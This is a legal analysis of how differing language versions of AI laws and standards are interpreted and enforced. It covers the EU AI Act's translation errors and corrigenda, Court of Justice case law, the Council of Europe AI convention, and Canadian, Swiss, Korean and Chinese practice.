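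Davenport, who leads a working group on the AI standards, explains that each harmonised standard has an annex, which he calls Annex ZA, showing which clauses correspond to which legal provisions. However, Annex ZA in the 2019 CENELEC standard only lists the international publications to which that standard refers, so the name alone does not reliably show what the annex contains.

The effect of a disagreement depends on its direction:

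- If the standard requires less than the Act, the presumption does not cover the missing part. A standard that limited harm to physical injury would not help the provider of a discriminatory recruitment tool.
- If the standard requires more, the Act's duty stays the same. A provider may ignore the extra requirement, but it may lose the presumption and have to prove its compliance another way.
- If the two use one word for different activities, the provider must look at the activities. The Dresden company would not gain a presumption by completing one step of a standard that required three.

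As adopted in 2024, Article 40 also limits the presumption of conformity for high-risk systems to the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III. The duty to have a quality management system is in Section 3. On a literal reading, even a cited standard on quality management would not create a presumption for that duty, although following it would still be good evidence of compliance.

A standard can also resolve a doubt caused by a translation. Davenport quotes the Commission's request to the standards bodies, which defines "accuracy" as an AI system's ability to perform the task its developers designed it for, and distinguishes this from the narrower statistical measure. According to Davenport, the planned standard on information for deployers will repeat the definition. A Spanish provider that follows the standard would then know that "precisión" in the Act does not refer to the machine-learning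 measurement of that name.

The official versions of a standard could also disagree. A German provider that had followed the German version would have a good argument for the presumption of conformity, even if the English version required more. An authority could still try to show that the system did not meet the Act's requirements.

### The Court's rulings on standards

Private organisations write harmonised standards, but the Court of Justice treats them as part of EU law. It first held this in James Elliott Construction (2016). An Irish builder used crushed stone from Irish Asphalt under a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the building. The two companies disagreed about whether the stone met their contract, which referred to an Irish standard that implemented a harmonised European one.

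The Court held that it could interpret the European standard because the Commission had requested and supervised the standard, and because its citation in the Official Journal had legal effects. A national court that has to decide what "Risikobewertung" means in a harmonised AI standard could therefore refer the question to the Court. The Court would probably compare the official versions, as it does with legislation, although it would have three main texts instead of 24.

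The ruling also held that the presumption, which helped a product to circulate in the EU, did not bind the Irish court when it decided whether the seller had fulfilled its contract. By the same reasoning, the buyer of an AI system could claim that it was defective under their contract even if the provider had followed a harmonised standard.

People also need to be able to read these standards, which standards bodies normally sell. In Public.Resource.Org (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for four harmonised standards connected with toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests, including their copyright. The Court annulled the refusal. It held that disclosure served an overriding public interest, because the standards were part of EU law and people had to be able to find out what the law required. It did not decide whether copyright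 can protect standards.

The ruling concerned access to existing documents and did not require anyone to translate them. A Slovak company could use the ruling to request a harmonised AI standard free of charge and still receive it only in English. Whether an authority could enforce a text that was unavailable in the company's language is a separate question.

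## Whether a company can rely on its own language version

The EU publishes the AI Act in 24 languages so that people can read their duties in their own language. But the Court of Justice may interpret a provision in a way that one of those versions does not express, and its interpretation binds everyone. A Czech or Hungarian provider can therefore follow its own version word for word and still break the law. Authorities and courts then have to decide whether the provider should bear the consequences of the EU institutions' mistake.

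### A duty to compare versions

No EU law requires companies to compare language versions. Van der Jeught, who works at the Court but writes in a personal capacity, argues that the duty exists in practice, because people who relied on a single version have lost their cases. CILFIT and Consorzio concern judges, but a company has good reason to compare the versions if a judge may do so later.

In 2005, Dutch prosecutors charged the farmer Dirk Endendijk with unlawfully tethering 25 calves. He had used rope, but the Dutch version of the directive on calves referred to "kettingen" (chains). The English "tether", the French "attache" and the corresponding German and Italian words are more general. In 2008 the Court held that tying up a calf by any means counts as tethering, so Endendijk had committed an offence. The EU did not correct the Dutch text until 2015.

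Hans Röser, a German winemaker, added concentrate from Italian grapes to 1,659 litres of young wine. A German court acquitted him based on the German text. In 1986 the Court of Justice accepted that this text was unclear and could be read as he had read it, but found the English, French and Italian versions unambiguous, so the prosecution could continue. Advocate General Mancini had called that conclusion "very severe".

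Heuschen & Schrouff, a Dutch importer of rice paper from Vietnam, followed a faulty Dutch text in its customs declaration. An Amsterdam court compared four other language versions and held that nobody could reasonably expect the importer to do the same. The Dutch authorities had also applied the faulty text for a long time. But in 2008 the Court of Justice followed the other versions. In a parallel case, the EU courts found the company negligent because an experienced importer should have made enquiries. Van der Jeught mostly calls the sum the company owed a fine, but the dispute was about import duties, so this case is weaker evidence about punishment than the other two.

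The Court was more generous in *On Air Media* (2025). In 2020, Romania gave two companies pandemic grants of about €1,945 each, under a scheme that excluded "undertakings in difficulty". The Romanian version of the EU regulation exempted small companies *at least* three years old from this exclusion, while the other versions exempted those *less than* three years old. The companies were 13 and 18 years old. The Commission corrected the Romanian text in 2021, and the authorities then demanded the money back.

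The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case-Law Digest* (2025) reports that the companies could keep their grants. The Court held that they could not be criticised for failing to check other language versions, because the Romanian wording was not difficult to interpret.

In a later article, *The duty to compare language versions of EU law* (2026), Van der Jeught finds this hard to reconcile with the Dutch cases, since "chains" was as clear as "at least three years". The Romanian rule also had an odd result that might have made a careful reader suspicious, because it helped old companies in trouble but not new ones. He concludes that the Court seems to expect people to consult other versions only when they have reason to doubt their own, but has never defined how much doubt is enough.

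The cases are easier to reconcile in light of what the parties had relied on besides their own language versions. The Court protects legitimate expectations when authorities have given someone "precise, unconditional and consistent assurances". The Romanian companies had official decisions awarding them the money under a scheme that the Commission had approved, whereas Endendijk had only the Dutch text. Most AI providers will be in his position, although one that had received a clear written answer from the competent authority about a duty would be closer to the Romanian companies.

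### The dispute over legal certainty

Legal certainty requires that people can find out what the law demands of them. Schilling (2010), in *Beyond Multilingualism*, accepts that EU law needs a uniform interpretation, because otherwise the same law would treat people differently depending on their language. But he considers uniform interpretation inadequate where a citizen has every reason to trust the version in her own language. He proposes that courts weigh her expectations against equal treatment in each case. His more radical reform would give every EU law only one authentic version.

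Elina Paunio and Jérémie Van Meerbeeck, whose work Van der Jeught summarises, are less worried. They argue that every legal rule leaves room for interpretation, even in a single language, so the law cannot be fully predictable. In their view, people can instead trust the Court to find an acceptable solution for all the versions.

This is a good answer to the complaint that 24 texts make the law less predictable than one, but a weaker one for Endendijk, who had to decide how to tie up his calves more than two years before the Court ruled. The word "chains" gave him no hint of a wider meaning, so his problem wasn't the ordinary vagueness of legal language either. Van der Jeught notes that Van Meerbeeck himself argues that legal certainty should primarily benefit the individual, not the authorities.

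Schilling's single authentic version would remove the conflict between versions, but it would place a heavy burden on companies. A Slovenian provider can now rely on most of the Slovenian version of the AI Act, because most of it is correct. If only the English text were authentic, the provider would have to check every duty in a foreign language. Szabados argues in *The Role of Language in Legal Interpretation* that the present system already has this effect, because the case law seems to require private persons to consult other versions.

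Schilling's case-by-case balancing is more practical, and the Court came close to it in *On Air Media*, where it gave the regulation one meaning in every language and then protected two companies from the financial consequences. Van der Jeught wants national courts to give the same protection to anyone who relied on a faulty version in good faith.

A court can accept the uniform meaning of a rule without punishing the person who misread it, as a Dutch court did for Endendijk. After the Court of Justice ruled, the prosecutor asked the court in Zutphen for a fine of €250. The judge convicted Endendijk but imposed no penalty, because he was a conscientious farmer and his case had helped to clarify the law. This is a single decision by a local court, and Van der Jeught warns that it may conflict with the Court of Justice's case law.

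### Laws never published in a person's language

The Court of Justice of the European Union gives people much stronger protection when the law does not exist in their language. When ten countries joined the EU in May 2004, the Official Journal had not yet published all existing EU law in their languages. Skoma-Lux, a Czech wine importer, was fined for customs infringements it had allegedly committed between March and May of that year. The Official Journal did not publish the Czech version of the customs rules until 27 August.

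The customs authorities replied that the Czech text had been available online and at customs offices, and that an experienced importer knew the rules. In 2007 the Court held that an authority cannot enforce an EU regulation against individuals in a member state until the Official Journal has published it in that state's language, even if they could have learned its contents another way.

Johnston reported in *Breach of EU law not published in Czech cannot be punished* (Radio Prague) that the Skoma-Lux ruling could affect dozens of Czech cases. But according to the law firm KSB's *Judgment Summary* (2008), the Czech Supreme Administrative Court held that people could not rely on the ruling if they had not challenged the decisions in their cases before its date.

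A provider whose language version was published with an error could try to extend this protection to its own case. It might argue that the Czech AI Act contains an Article 19, but the Official Journal has never published a Czech version of that article that requires providers to keep logs, so a Czech reader has no more access to this duty than to one in an untranslated regulation.

The Court has not accepted this extension. It decided Endendijk less than four months after Skoma-Lux and still applied a meaning that the Dutch text did not express. Van der Jeught explains the difference by saying that people can rely fully on the formal requirement of publication, but only partly on the content of what has been published. This distinction is easy for courts to apply, but it produces strange results. An importer that knew the rules escaped its fine because they were published late, while a farmer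 who had read his own country's official text was guilty.

An omission would be a harder case than a mistranslation. If the Official Journal left a whole paragraph out of one language version, it would never have published that duty in that language, and Skoma-Lux would apply more naturally. In a 2009 case about a secret list of items banned from aircraft cabins, the Court refused to enforce rules missing from the Official Journal (Court of Justice of the European Union, *A list of articles prohibited on board aeroplanes cannot be enforced*, 2009). None of the known errors in the AI Act omits a whole paragraph.

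The same reasoning partly answers the question about technical standards available only in English. Because harmonised standards are voluntary, an authority cannot fine a Slovak provider merely for departing from one. The Court dealt with compulsory standards in Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd (2022), a case about measuring cigarette emissions. It held that standards not published in the Official Journal do not bind the public, but may bind companies that have access to the official text. It did not decide whether that text must be in the company's language.

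### How a corrigendum is made

The German definition of biometric categorisation was missing the word "nicht", and the time taken to correct it shows how long a company may have to work with a faulty text.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 July 2024 | The Official Journal publishes the Act, including the German error |
| 2 February 2025 | The prohibition that depends on the definition begins to apply |
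| 2 August 2025 | The Act's rules on fines for prohibited practices begin to apply |
| 17 September 2025 | The Council sends out a draft correction, with eight days for comments |
| 9 October 2025 | The Official Journal publishes the corrigendum |

The German text was wrong for 454 days, but the correction was published only 22 days after the Council had a draft. Most of the delay came earlier, while somebody had to notice the error, report it and prepare the correction.

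*Correction of Errors in Legal Acts of the European Union* (Baryń and Kowalski, 2024) explains that the procedure for correcting an error depends on when it arose. If it arose after the presidents of the institutions had signed the law, the lawyer-linguists of the Council and Parliament can settle the correction between themselves. If it arose earlier, as translation errors usually do, the Council also consults the member states. It publishes the correction if nobody objects and the presidency agrees. A formal procedure, in which ministers adopt the text, is also available on request.

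In Parliament, a committee examines the draft before the 24-hour period for requesting a vote begins. The Council of the European Union used the procedure with consultation for the German correction and again for the Czech one.

The Commission is more cautious when it corrects its own laws. If an error affects the substance, it adopts a new legal act whose preamble explains the error. It did this 73 times in 2022. Parliament and the Council seem to have done so only once, in 2005, and otherwise use corrigenda even for important changes. Two days before the GDPR began to apply, a corrigendum changed "and" to "or" in the rule on which companies need a data protection officer. Only the new wording required an officer at companies that handled sensitive data on a large scale but no criminal records.

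### Whether a correction applies to the past

A corrigendum has no date of entry into force, because it isn't a new law. Baryń and Kowalski explain that it replaces the faulty text from the beginning, as corrections to treaties do under the Vienna Convention. Formally, the German definition has therefore contained the word "nicht" since 2024.

In *On Air Media*, decided on the day the German corrigendum appeared, the Court held that the correction of the Romanian text applied retroactively, although the correcting regulation was to enter into force 20 days after publication. Otherwise, two clear but incompatible versions would have been valid for more than six years.

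The ruling concerned a correcting regulation, not a corrigendum, but the Court's reasoning applies to both. Retroactive effect is also easier to justify for a corrigendum, because it has no later start date. A German company is therefore unlikely to succeed in arguing that the corrected definition applies only from 9 October 2025.

Legal scholars have criticised this approach. Michal Bobek, later an Advocate General, argued in 2009 that substantive corrigenda should apply only to the future. As Van der Jeught recounts, Bobek also considered a compromise under which a correction would apply retroactively only if a reasonably careful reader could have spotted the error. But he doubted that this would work, because one reader may be alarmed by a missing comma that another does not notice. Baryń and Kowalski recommend that Parliament and the Council use correcting acts for substantive errors,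 because these acts normally apply only from their entry into force.

The date of a correction matters less for a company's duty than this debate suggests, because uniform interpretation gives the law the same meaning with or without a correction. It is still unclear whether an authority may penalise a company for what it did while the published German text supported the opposite reading. *On Air Media* shows that a correction can apply retroactively without having all its usual consequences.

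### Fines under unclear wording

The maximum fine under the AI Act depends on the kind of duty breached. In each row, the maximum is the higher of the two amounts, except for small and medium-sized companies fined under Article 99, which face the lower one.

| Breach | Maximum fine | A wording that could lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 99) | €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly turnover | The German definition of biometric categorisation |
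| Duties of providers, deployers and others (Article 99) | €15 million or 3% | The Czech rule on logs |
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models (Article 101) | €15 million or 3% | The French term for adversarial testing |

European human rights law bars states from punishing people for acts they could not have known were punishable. Van der Jeught cites two judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. In Scoppola, the court held that people must be able to tell from the wording of the law, if necessary with the help of the courts' interpretation, what will make them criminally liable. In Streletz, Kessler and Krenz, it accepted that courts may develop the law if the result fits the essence of the offence and people could reasonably have foreseen it.

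The AI Act's fines are administrative, but a severe administrative fine that is meant to punish can count as criminal for this purpose, and a fine of up to 7% of turnover probably would. The Court of Justice held in Könecke (1984) that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis.

A company would argue that its legal basis is the version published in its own language. An authority would reply that the basis is the provision in all 24 language versions, and that the Court has warned since 1967 against relying on only one. Endendijk's conviction and the ruling against Röser support the authority. However, neither case involved a fine of millions of euros, and in Röser's case the Court accepted that the German text was unclear.

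Van der Jeught proposes a rule of leniency under which courts in criminal cases would not enforce a duty against a person whose own language version is wrong or ambiguous. He would make exceptions for bad faith and for errors the person could easily have detected. He suspects bad faith in Schumacher (1981), where a company charged in Denmark with making false customs declarations had based them on the German wording. An AI provider that searched the 24 language versions for the weakest duty could hardly claim to have relied on its own.

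This rule is a proposal, but the Act already leaves some room for it. Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider of a general-purpose model only for an intentional or negligent breach. Article 99 mentions intention and negligence only among the factors that authorities must consider. The GDPR has a similar list, and in Deutsche Wohnen (2023) the Court held that authorities may fine a company under the GDPR only for an intentional or negligent breach. If the Court reads Article 99 the same way, a company that had no reason to doubt its own language version should escape a fine.

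The German camera company from the earlier example, whose system guesses the ethnic origin of passers-by, would have a fairly strong defence for the period before October 2025, because the German definition clearly excluded its product. The authority's best reply is that the definition probably contradicted recital 16. The corrigendum did not change that recital, which suggests that the recital's German text already described minor features of other services as the exception. The company has no such defence after 9 October 2025.

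The difference between language versions may also not matter because the provision on fines did not yet apply. Suppose a Hungarian provider of a model with systemic risk did not report a serious incident in September 2025 because it had expected the failure. The Commission could not fine it for that month, because Article 101 began to apply only in August 2026.

### A Czech provider without logs

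Suppose a company in Brno starts selling a recruitment tool in January 2028. The tool runs on the company's own servers and can log how it ranks each applicant, but the company has turned logging off. In April, a rejected applicant complains of discrimination. The market surveillance authority asks for the logs, and the company replies that the Czech version of Article 19 requires "uživatelé" (users) to keep them.

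The duty to keep logs does not apply before December 2027. If the Official Journal has published the Czech correction by then, this defence fails, because the faulty wording will never have governed anyone's conduct. The case is difficult only if the correction is still missing. Such a delay would be long, but the Dutch text on calves remained wrong for seven years after the Court pointed out the problem.

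The company's strongest argument, drawn from *On Air Media*, is that its own language version was official and gave the duty to somebody else, so it had no reason to look at the English. The institutions had known about the error since at least March 2026 and had left it in place. In *Skoma-Lux*, the Court objected to making individuals "bear the adverse consequences" of the administration's failure to publish a law properly. The company could also argue that the authority would have warned providers if it had noticed the error itself.

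The authority would answer that the Czech text was not clear, since "uživatel" is undefined and Article 16 gives the same duty to the provider. If "users" meant deployers, Article 19 would also be redundant, because Article 26 already covers deployers. Most importantly, Article 99 sets the fine for breaches of Article 16, so the authority could justify it without relying on the faulty word.

It could also distinguish the Romanian case. No authority had told the company that it could do without logs, and the company was defending itself against a penalty, not trying to keep money that the state had awarded it. As in Heuschen & Schrouff, a professional seller of regulated products should make enquiries. The company would have found the answer in the Council's draft correction, which was publicly available online.

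The company could respond that a draft does not change the law, but it has no good answer to Article 16. That article is in the same Czech text, so the company would have found the duty by reading its own version carefully, without comparing languages.

A court would therefore very probably find a breach and require the company to start keeping logs. The fine is less certain. If the company's yearly turnover is €20 million, the maximum fine is 3% of that, or €600,000. The actual fine should be well below the maximum because of the faulty wording, especially if the company switched on the logs as soon as the authority contacted it. Article 99 also allows member states to provide for warnings, which would suit a first breach in good faith.

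The company would have a stronger case if it had written to the authority before launch, quoting both articles and asking who had to keep the logs. If the authority had clearly answered that users had to keep them, the company would have had the same kind of assurance as the Romanian companies. If the authority had not answered, the letter would be evidence of the company's good faith, but also proof that it had noticed the contradiction. The company should have kept the logs while it waited for an answer, because storing them would have cost far less than the possible fine.

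## AI treaties and countries with several legal languages

Outside the EU, AI rules usually have fewer authentic language versions than the AI Act. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI and Canadian federal law each have two, Swiss federal law has three, and South Korea and mainland China give legal force to only one. The methods for settling differences between versions also vary. The EU Court looks mainly to a rule's purpose and general scheme, Canadian courts start from the meaning the two versions share, and world trade adjudicators often start from a dictionary. The same pair of words can therefore lead to different duties depending on who interprets them.

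### The Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Countries that join must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including Canada, Switzerland, Japan and the United States, but no other ratification. Five signatories must ratify the convention before it can take effect, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so on that count the convention still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them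 from member states. It takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the last required ratification. If that ratification came on 10 January 2027, the convention would take effect on 1 May.

The convention's duties fall on states, which must apply them to public authorities and to companies acting for those authorities. For other companies, a state can apply the same principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures". According to Overheid.nl, Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, while the EU will apply the convention to companies through the AI Act. A difference between the English and French texts can therefore affect a company only through the law that implements the convention.

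### Article 16 in English and French

Article 16 requires states to adopt measures to manage the risks and impacts of AI systems. The English wording below is from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), and the French is from the Council of Europe's *Convention-cadre du Conseil de l'Europe sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024).

| Provision | English | French | Possible difference |
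|---|---|---|---|
| 16(1) | assessment | évaluer (to assess) | None |
| 16(2)(c) | where appropriate | le cas échéant (if the case arises) | How freely a state can decide not to consider the views of the people affected |
| 16(2)(e) | monitoring for risks | suivi des risques (following of risks) | Looking for new risks, or keeping track of known ones |
| 16(2)(g) | testing | essai préalable (prior testing) | Whether the test must come first |
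| 16(3) | inform the risk management measures | pris en compte pour l'élaboration (taken into account in drawing up) | Whether past harm must also lead to changes in existing measures |

The French word "évaluer" causes less confusion in Article 16 of the convention than in Article 55 of the AI Act, because Article 16 has no separate duty of "evaluation" that could be confused with assessment. The convention's French text also consistently uses "essai" for testing in Articles 3, 13 and 16, whereas the French AI Act uses several words.

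Most of the other differences disappear when the text is read in full. Article 16(1) requires measures to identify risks, and paragraph 2(d) requires repeating them throughout the system's life. A police force therefore has to keep looking for new weaknesses in its facial recognition system, although it might track only the known ones if it read "suivi des risques" alone.

A less obvious difference in Article 3(3) affects whether the convention covers a test at all. The article exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could "interfere with" human rights. The French text uses "porter atteinte", which it also uses in Article 5 where the English has "undermine". In human rights law, a state may be able to justify an interference. For example, filming passers-by to test a camera system interferes with their privacy even if the law allows it. A French reader who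 took "porter atteinte" in its stronger sense might think that a test loses the exemption only if it violates rights. The two phrases overlap enough that a court would probably give them the same meaning, but the lower English threshold is safer for planning tests.

### Article 33 step by step

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 contains the general rules for interpreting treaties. Article 33 covers treaties with more than one authentic text:

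1. Check whether the treaty gives one text priority. If it does not, all the authenticated texts have equal authority.
2. Set aside other translations, unless the treaty or the parties have made them authentic.
3. Presume that the terms have the same meaning in each authentic text.
4. If a comparison reveals a difference, apply the ordinary rules in Articles 31 and 32. These start with the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and allow recourse to the drafting history.
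5. If the difference remains, adopt the meaning that "best reconciles the texts", having regard to the treaty's object and purpose.

The International Court of Justice used the last step in LaGrand (2001). Germany had sued the United States over the death sentence of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, and the court ordered the United States to try to prevent his execution while the case was pending. Arizona executed him anyway. The English text of the court's statute refers to provisional measures that "ought to be taken", which could be read as advice, but the French text uses "doivent être prises" (must be taken). The court held that its orders for such measures were binding, because the statute's purpose was to let it settle disputes effectively. It also held that Article 33(4) reflects customary international law, so the rule applied even though the United States never ratified the Vienna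 Convention.

The French phrase "essai préalable" ("prior testing") is an example of how the steps would work for AI. Suppose a state that has joined the Framework Convention allows its tax office to install a major update to a fraud-detection system on Monday and test it on Friday. The English text requires testing systems "when they are significantly modified", so the Friday test might be enough. The French text requires prior testing in the same situation.

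The convention's closing clause makes English and French equally authentic, so neither prevails. German and Italian translations are not authoritative. The presumption that both authentic texts mean the same thing favours reading "préalable" (prior) as repetition, since the French sentence goes on to say "avant leur mise à disposition" (before making them available). But the adjective also applies to modifications, and nothing else in the sentence sets the timing for those.

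Context helps at the fourth step because Article 16(1) requires states to prevent risks as well as reduce them, and a test on Friday cannot prevent wrongful accusations made the Tuesday before. The Council of Europe (2024) also issued an explanatory report, which may help readers understand the convention but is not an authoritative interpretation.

If any doubt remained, the fifth step would favour testing before the update goes live, because a later test would satisfy only the English text. The tax office could still install an urgent security repair before testing it, since both texts require testing only where appropriate.

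No international court is tasked with confirming this reading. Under Article 29, states settle disputes about the convention by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The Conference of the Parties, where member countries meet, can make recommendations on interpretation.

### How the WTO's Appellate Body compares versions

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has applied these rules the most systematically. Its agreements are authentic in English, French and Spanish, and its Appellate Body heard appeals in trade disputes between governments. Prieto Ramos and Morales found that the Appellate Body compared language versions in 38 of the 148 reports it issued between 1995 and 2020 (26%). The share was 3.5% for the EU judgments in their sample. The Appellate Body's comparisons almost always covered all three languages.

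The Appellate Body found a divergence in nine of the 38 reports (24%), while the EU courts found one in 73% of their comparisons. One reason is that governments often cite another language version to support an argument, even when the versions do not conflict. In a dispute about magazines, Canada argued that the word "payment" in an exemption for subsidies had a broad meaning, because the French text uses "attribution" (granting) rather than "paiement". The Appellate Body still rejected Canada's argument that cheap postal rates for Canadian magazines fell within the exemption.

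The Appellate Body discussed the "ordinary meaning" of the words in all nine reports that found a divergence, and cited dictionaries in eight. It relied on wording alone in four of the nine and also considered purpose in the other five. The trade lawyer Petros Mavroidis, whom Prieto Ramos and Morales cite, objects that the Appellate Body should settle the meaning of a word only after considering context and purpose. In the US – Gambling case, the Appellate Body itself criticised a lower panel for treating dictionary definitions as the ordinary meaning, which it called "too mechanical".

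In the tax office example, this practice would start with the dictionary meaning of "préalable", which is "coming beforehand". The result would probably be the same as above, but it would depend less on purpose. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new members. Its last member left in November 2020.

### Canada's shared meaning rule

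The English and French versions of Canadian federal laws are equally authentic. When they differ, the courts look for the meaning they share. The Supreme Court of Canada set out this approach in R v Daoust (2004).

A court first compares the language versions. If one is ambiguous and the other is clear, the shared meaning is the clear one. If one is broader than the other, the shared meaning is normally the narrower one, because both versions include it. If they contradict each other outright, there is no shared meaning, and the court must use other methods of interpretation. When the court does find a shared meaning, it then checks whether that meaning agrees with the legislature's intent.

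In Daoust, an undercover police officer sold goods to a second-hand shop in Quebec and let the buyers believe the goods were stolen. Prosecutors charged two men with money laundering. The English and French versions of the offence both listed acts such as using, transporting or transferring criminal property, but not buying it. Only the English version added "or otherwise deals with". The Supreme Court followed the narrower French version, found that it fitted Parliament's intention, and upheld the acquittals. Parliament later added a similar general phrase to the French version.

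Checking the shared meaning against legislative intent can reverse the result. In Doré v Verdun (1997), a man fell on an icy pavement and missed a short deadline for notifying the city. The English version of the Civil Code of Quebec protected claims for bodily injury despite any contrary "stipulation", a word that suggests a contract. The French version used "disposition", which also covers legislation. The narrower, shared meaning would have left the city's statutory deadline in place. The Supreme Court adopted the broader French meaning because it matched the legislature's intention, so the man could continue his claim.

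### The Directive on Automated Decision-Making

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. It does not bind companies directly, but it affects suppliers through their contracts, because a department that buys a system must be able to test it and explain its decisions. The directive is government policy, not a statute, so a court would apply the shared meaning rule by analogy.

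Before a system goes into use, a Canadian department must complete an "Algorithmic Impact Assessment" (in French, "évaluation de l'incidence algorithmique"), a questionnaire that places the system in one of four impact levels. The French "incidence" means effect here, not frequency as in English. A consultant from Paris who knows the AI Act's "analyse d'impact" might expect a different kind of document. Both Canadian terms refer to the same questionnaire, so their shared meaning is easy to find.

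Systems above the lowest level also need a "peer review", or "examen par les pairs" in French. In either language, a manager could take "peers" to mean colleagues on the same team or the referees of a scientific journal. The directive makes the meaning clear in both versions by listing who can carry out the review, including qualified experts from government, universities and specialist firms, so the department has the same duty in each.

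A change to the definitions would show where the Canadian and EU methods differ. The English version of the Canadian directive defines an automated decision system as technology that "assists or replaces" human judgement. Suppose the French version covered only technology that replaces it, and a department used a tool to rank benefit claims by suspected fraud before an official decided each case.

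Both versions would cover a system that decided alone, but only the English would cover the ranking tool. A Canadian court would therefore start from the narrower definition, and the department would need neither an impact assessment nor a peer review unless there was good evidence of a wider intention. The EU Court would start from the purpose of protecting people against harmful automated decisions. It could well include the tool, because an official who sees a claim marked as suspicious may just follow the ranking. The Court took a similar approach in Inter-Environnement Bruxelles, where it extended environmental assessments to optional plans.

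A narrower meaning can also make a duty stricter. If Canada copied Article 16(2)(g) of the Framework Convention into a bilingual law, the English version would require "testing" and the French "essai préalable" (prior testing). The shared meaning would be the narrower one, prior testing. A department would then have less freedom than under the English version alone, because only a test before release would count.

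### Three equal versions in Switzerland

Swiss federal laws are equally binding in German, French and Italian. The Federal Supreme Court considers a provision's wording, history, purpose and context together, and follows the version that best expresses its true sense, even if the other two versions differ. The court does not favor a meaning because all three versions share it.

Suppose a future Swiss law required a yearly "Prüfung" of certain AI systems in German, an "audit" in French and a "verifica" in Italian. The German and Italian words could include a check by the company's own staff, while the French word suggests an independent auditor. A Canadian judge would lean towards the independent audit because it is the narrower meaning, whereas a Swiss judge would ask why Parliament wanted the check. If the parliamentary debates showed concern about companies approving their own systems,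 the Swiss judge would require an outside auditor. If Parliament had wanted to spare small firms the cost, an internal check could be enough.

Switzerland does not yet have such a law. In February 2025 its government chose to join the Framework Convention and change existing laws where necessary, rather than copy the AI Act. It signed the convention on 27 March 2025 and asked for a draft law for public consultation by the end of 2026. Parliament must then approve the draft, and voters can demand a referendum, so companies will have no Swiss version of Article 16 to comply with for some time.

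All three versions of the Swiss law will be authentic, but French is the only one of the three languages in which the convention is authentic. An official in Bern who drafts the German rule on testing from a German translation of the convention could miss the word "préalable" if the translator followed the English. French-speaking readers could notice the omission during the consultation, before the law binds anyone.

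### South Korea's single text

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Several organisations, including the government-funded Korea Legislation Research Institute, have published English translations for reference, but only the Korean text is binding. A court therefore does not have to reconcile a translation with the Korean text if the two differ.

Three Korean expressions could mislead a foreign tester who works from English:

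- **평가** (pyeongga) can mean assessment or evaluation. Developers of the largest models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations, must identify, "평가" and mitigate risks. A tester who reads "evaluate" and knows the ISO vocabulary might only compare the risks with criteria. The Korean list has no separate step for analysis, so the tester should include it.
- **노력하여야 한다** means "must make efforts". A business that offers high-impact AI must make efforts to assess its effects on fundamental rights beforehand. A translation with "must assess" would turn this into a strict duty, and one with "may assess" would remove it.
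- **인공지능이용사업자** literally means a business operator that uses AI. Some translators call it a "deployer", but the Act means a business that offers products or services using someone else's AI. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool for its own doctors is a deployer under the EU Act, but may be only a "user" in Korea, with far fewer duties.

### Safety and security in Chinese

Chinese uses one word, 安全 (anquan), for both safety and security. In English, AI developers usually use "safety" to mean that a system does not cause harm and "security" to mean that attackers cannot break into it or steal it. Korean shares the Chinese word, written 안전, but normally uses it for safety and uses 보안 for security.

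China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of services that are open to the public and can influence public opinion to carry out a "安全评估". Translators usually render this as "security assessment", but "安全" can also mean "safety". A British testing firm that relied on the translation might test only the security of the provider's servers, find no weaknesses and report that the chatbot had passed.

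In 2024 China's national cybersecurity standards committee published basic 安全 requirements for generative AI. Some translators render 安全 in the title as "safety" and others as "security", but the requirements cover much more than secure servers. They list 31 risks, from political content and discrimination to infringements of privacy. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a manual check, testers put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A model that gave 120 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 would score 88% and fail, even if its servers were secure.

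Translating the word as "safety" would not solve the problem either. A Western safety tester might check for weapons instructions and encouragement of self-harm but leave out political statements that are legal in the tester's own country and prohibited in China. The firm has to read the Chinese list of risks to find out what the test must cover.

French has a similar ambiguity, since "sécurité" can mean safety or security. The Framework Convention uses it in Article 12, on the reliability of AI systems. But a French reader can check the equally authentic English text, which uses "security", and cite it in a legal argument. The British firm has no second authentic text of the Chinese rules to check.

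A faulty translation also gives the firm's client little protection. The Romanian companies in *On Air Media* could point to an official EU text in their own language. A provider in Beijing or Seoul that submits the wrong tests can point only to an unofficial translation, and will have to repeat the work. It may then claim the cost from the testing firm. The firm can reduce this risk by putting the original term in its contract, next to a plain description of the tests, and having a local lawyer confirm that the two match.
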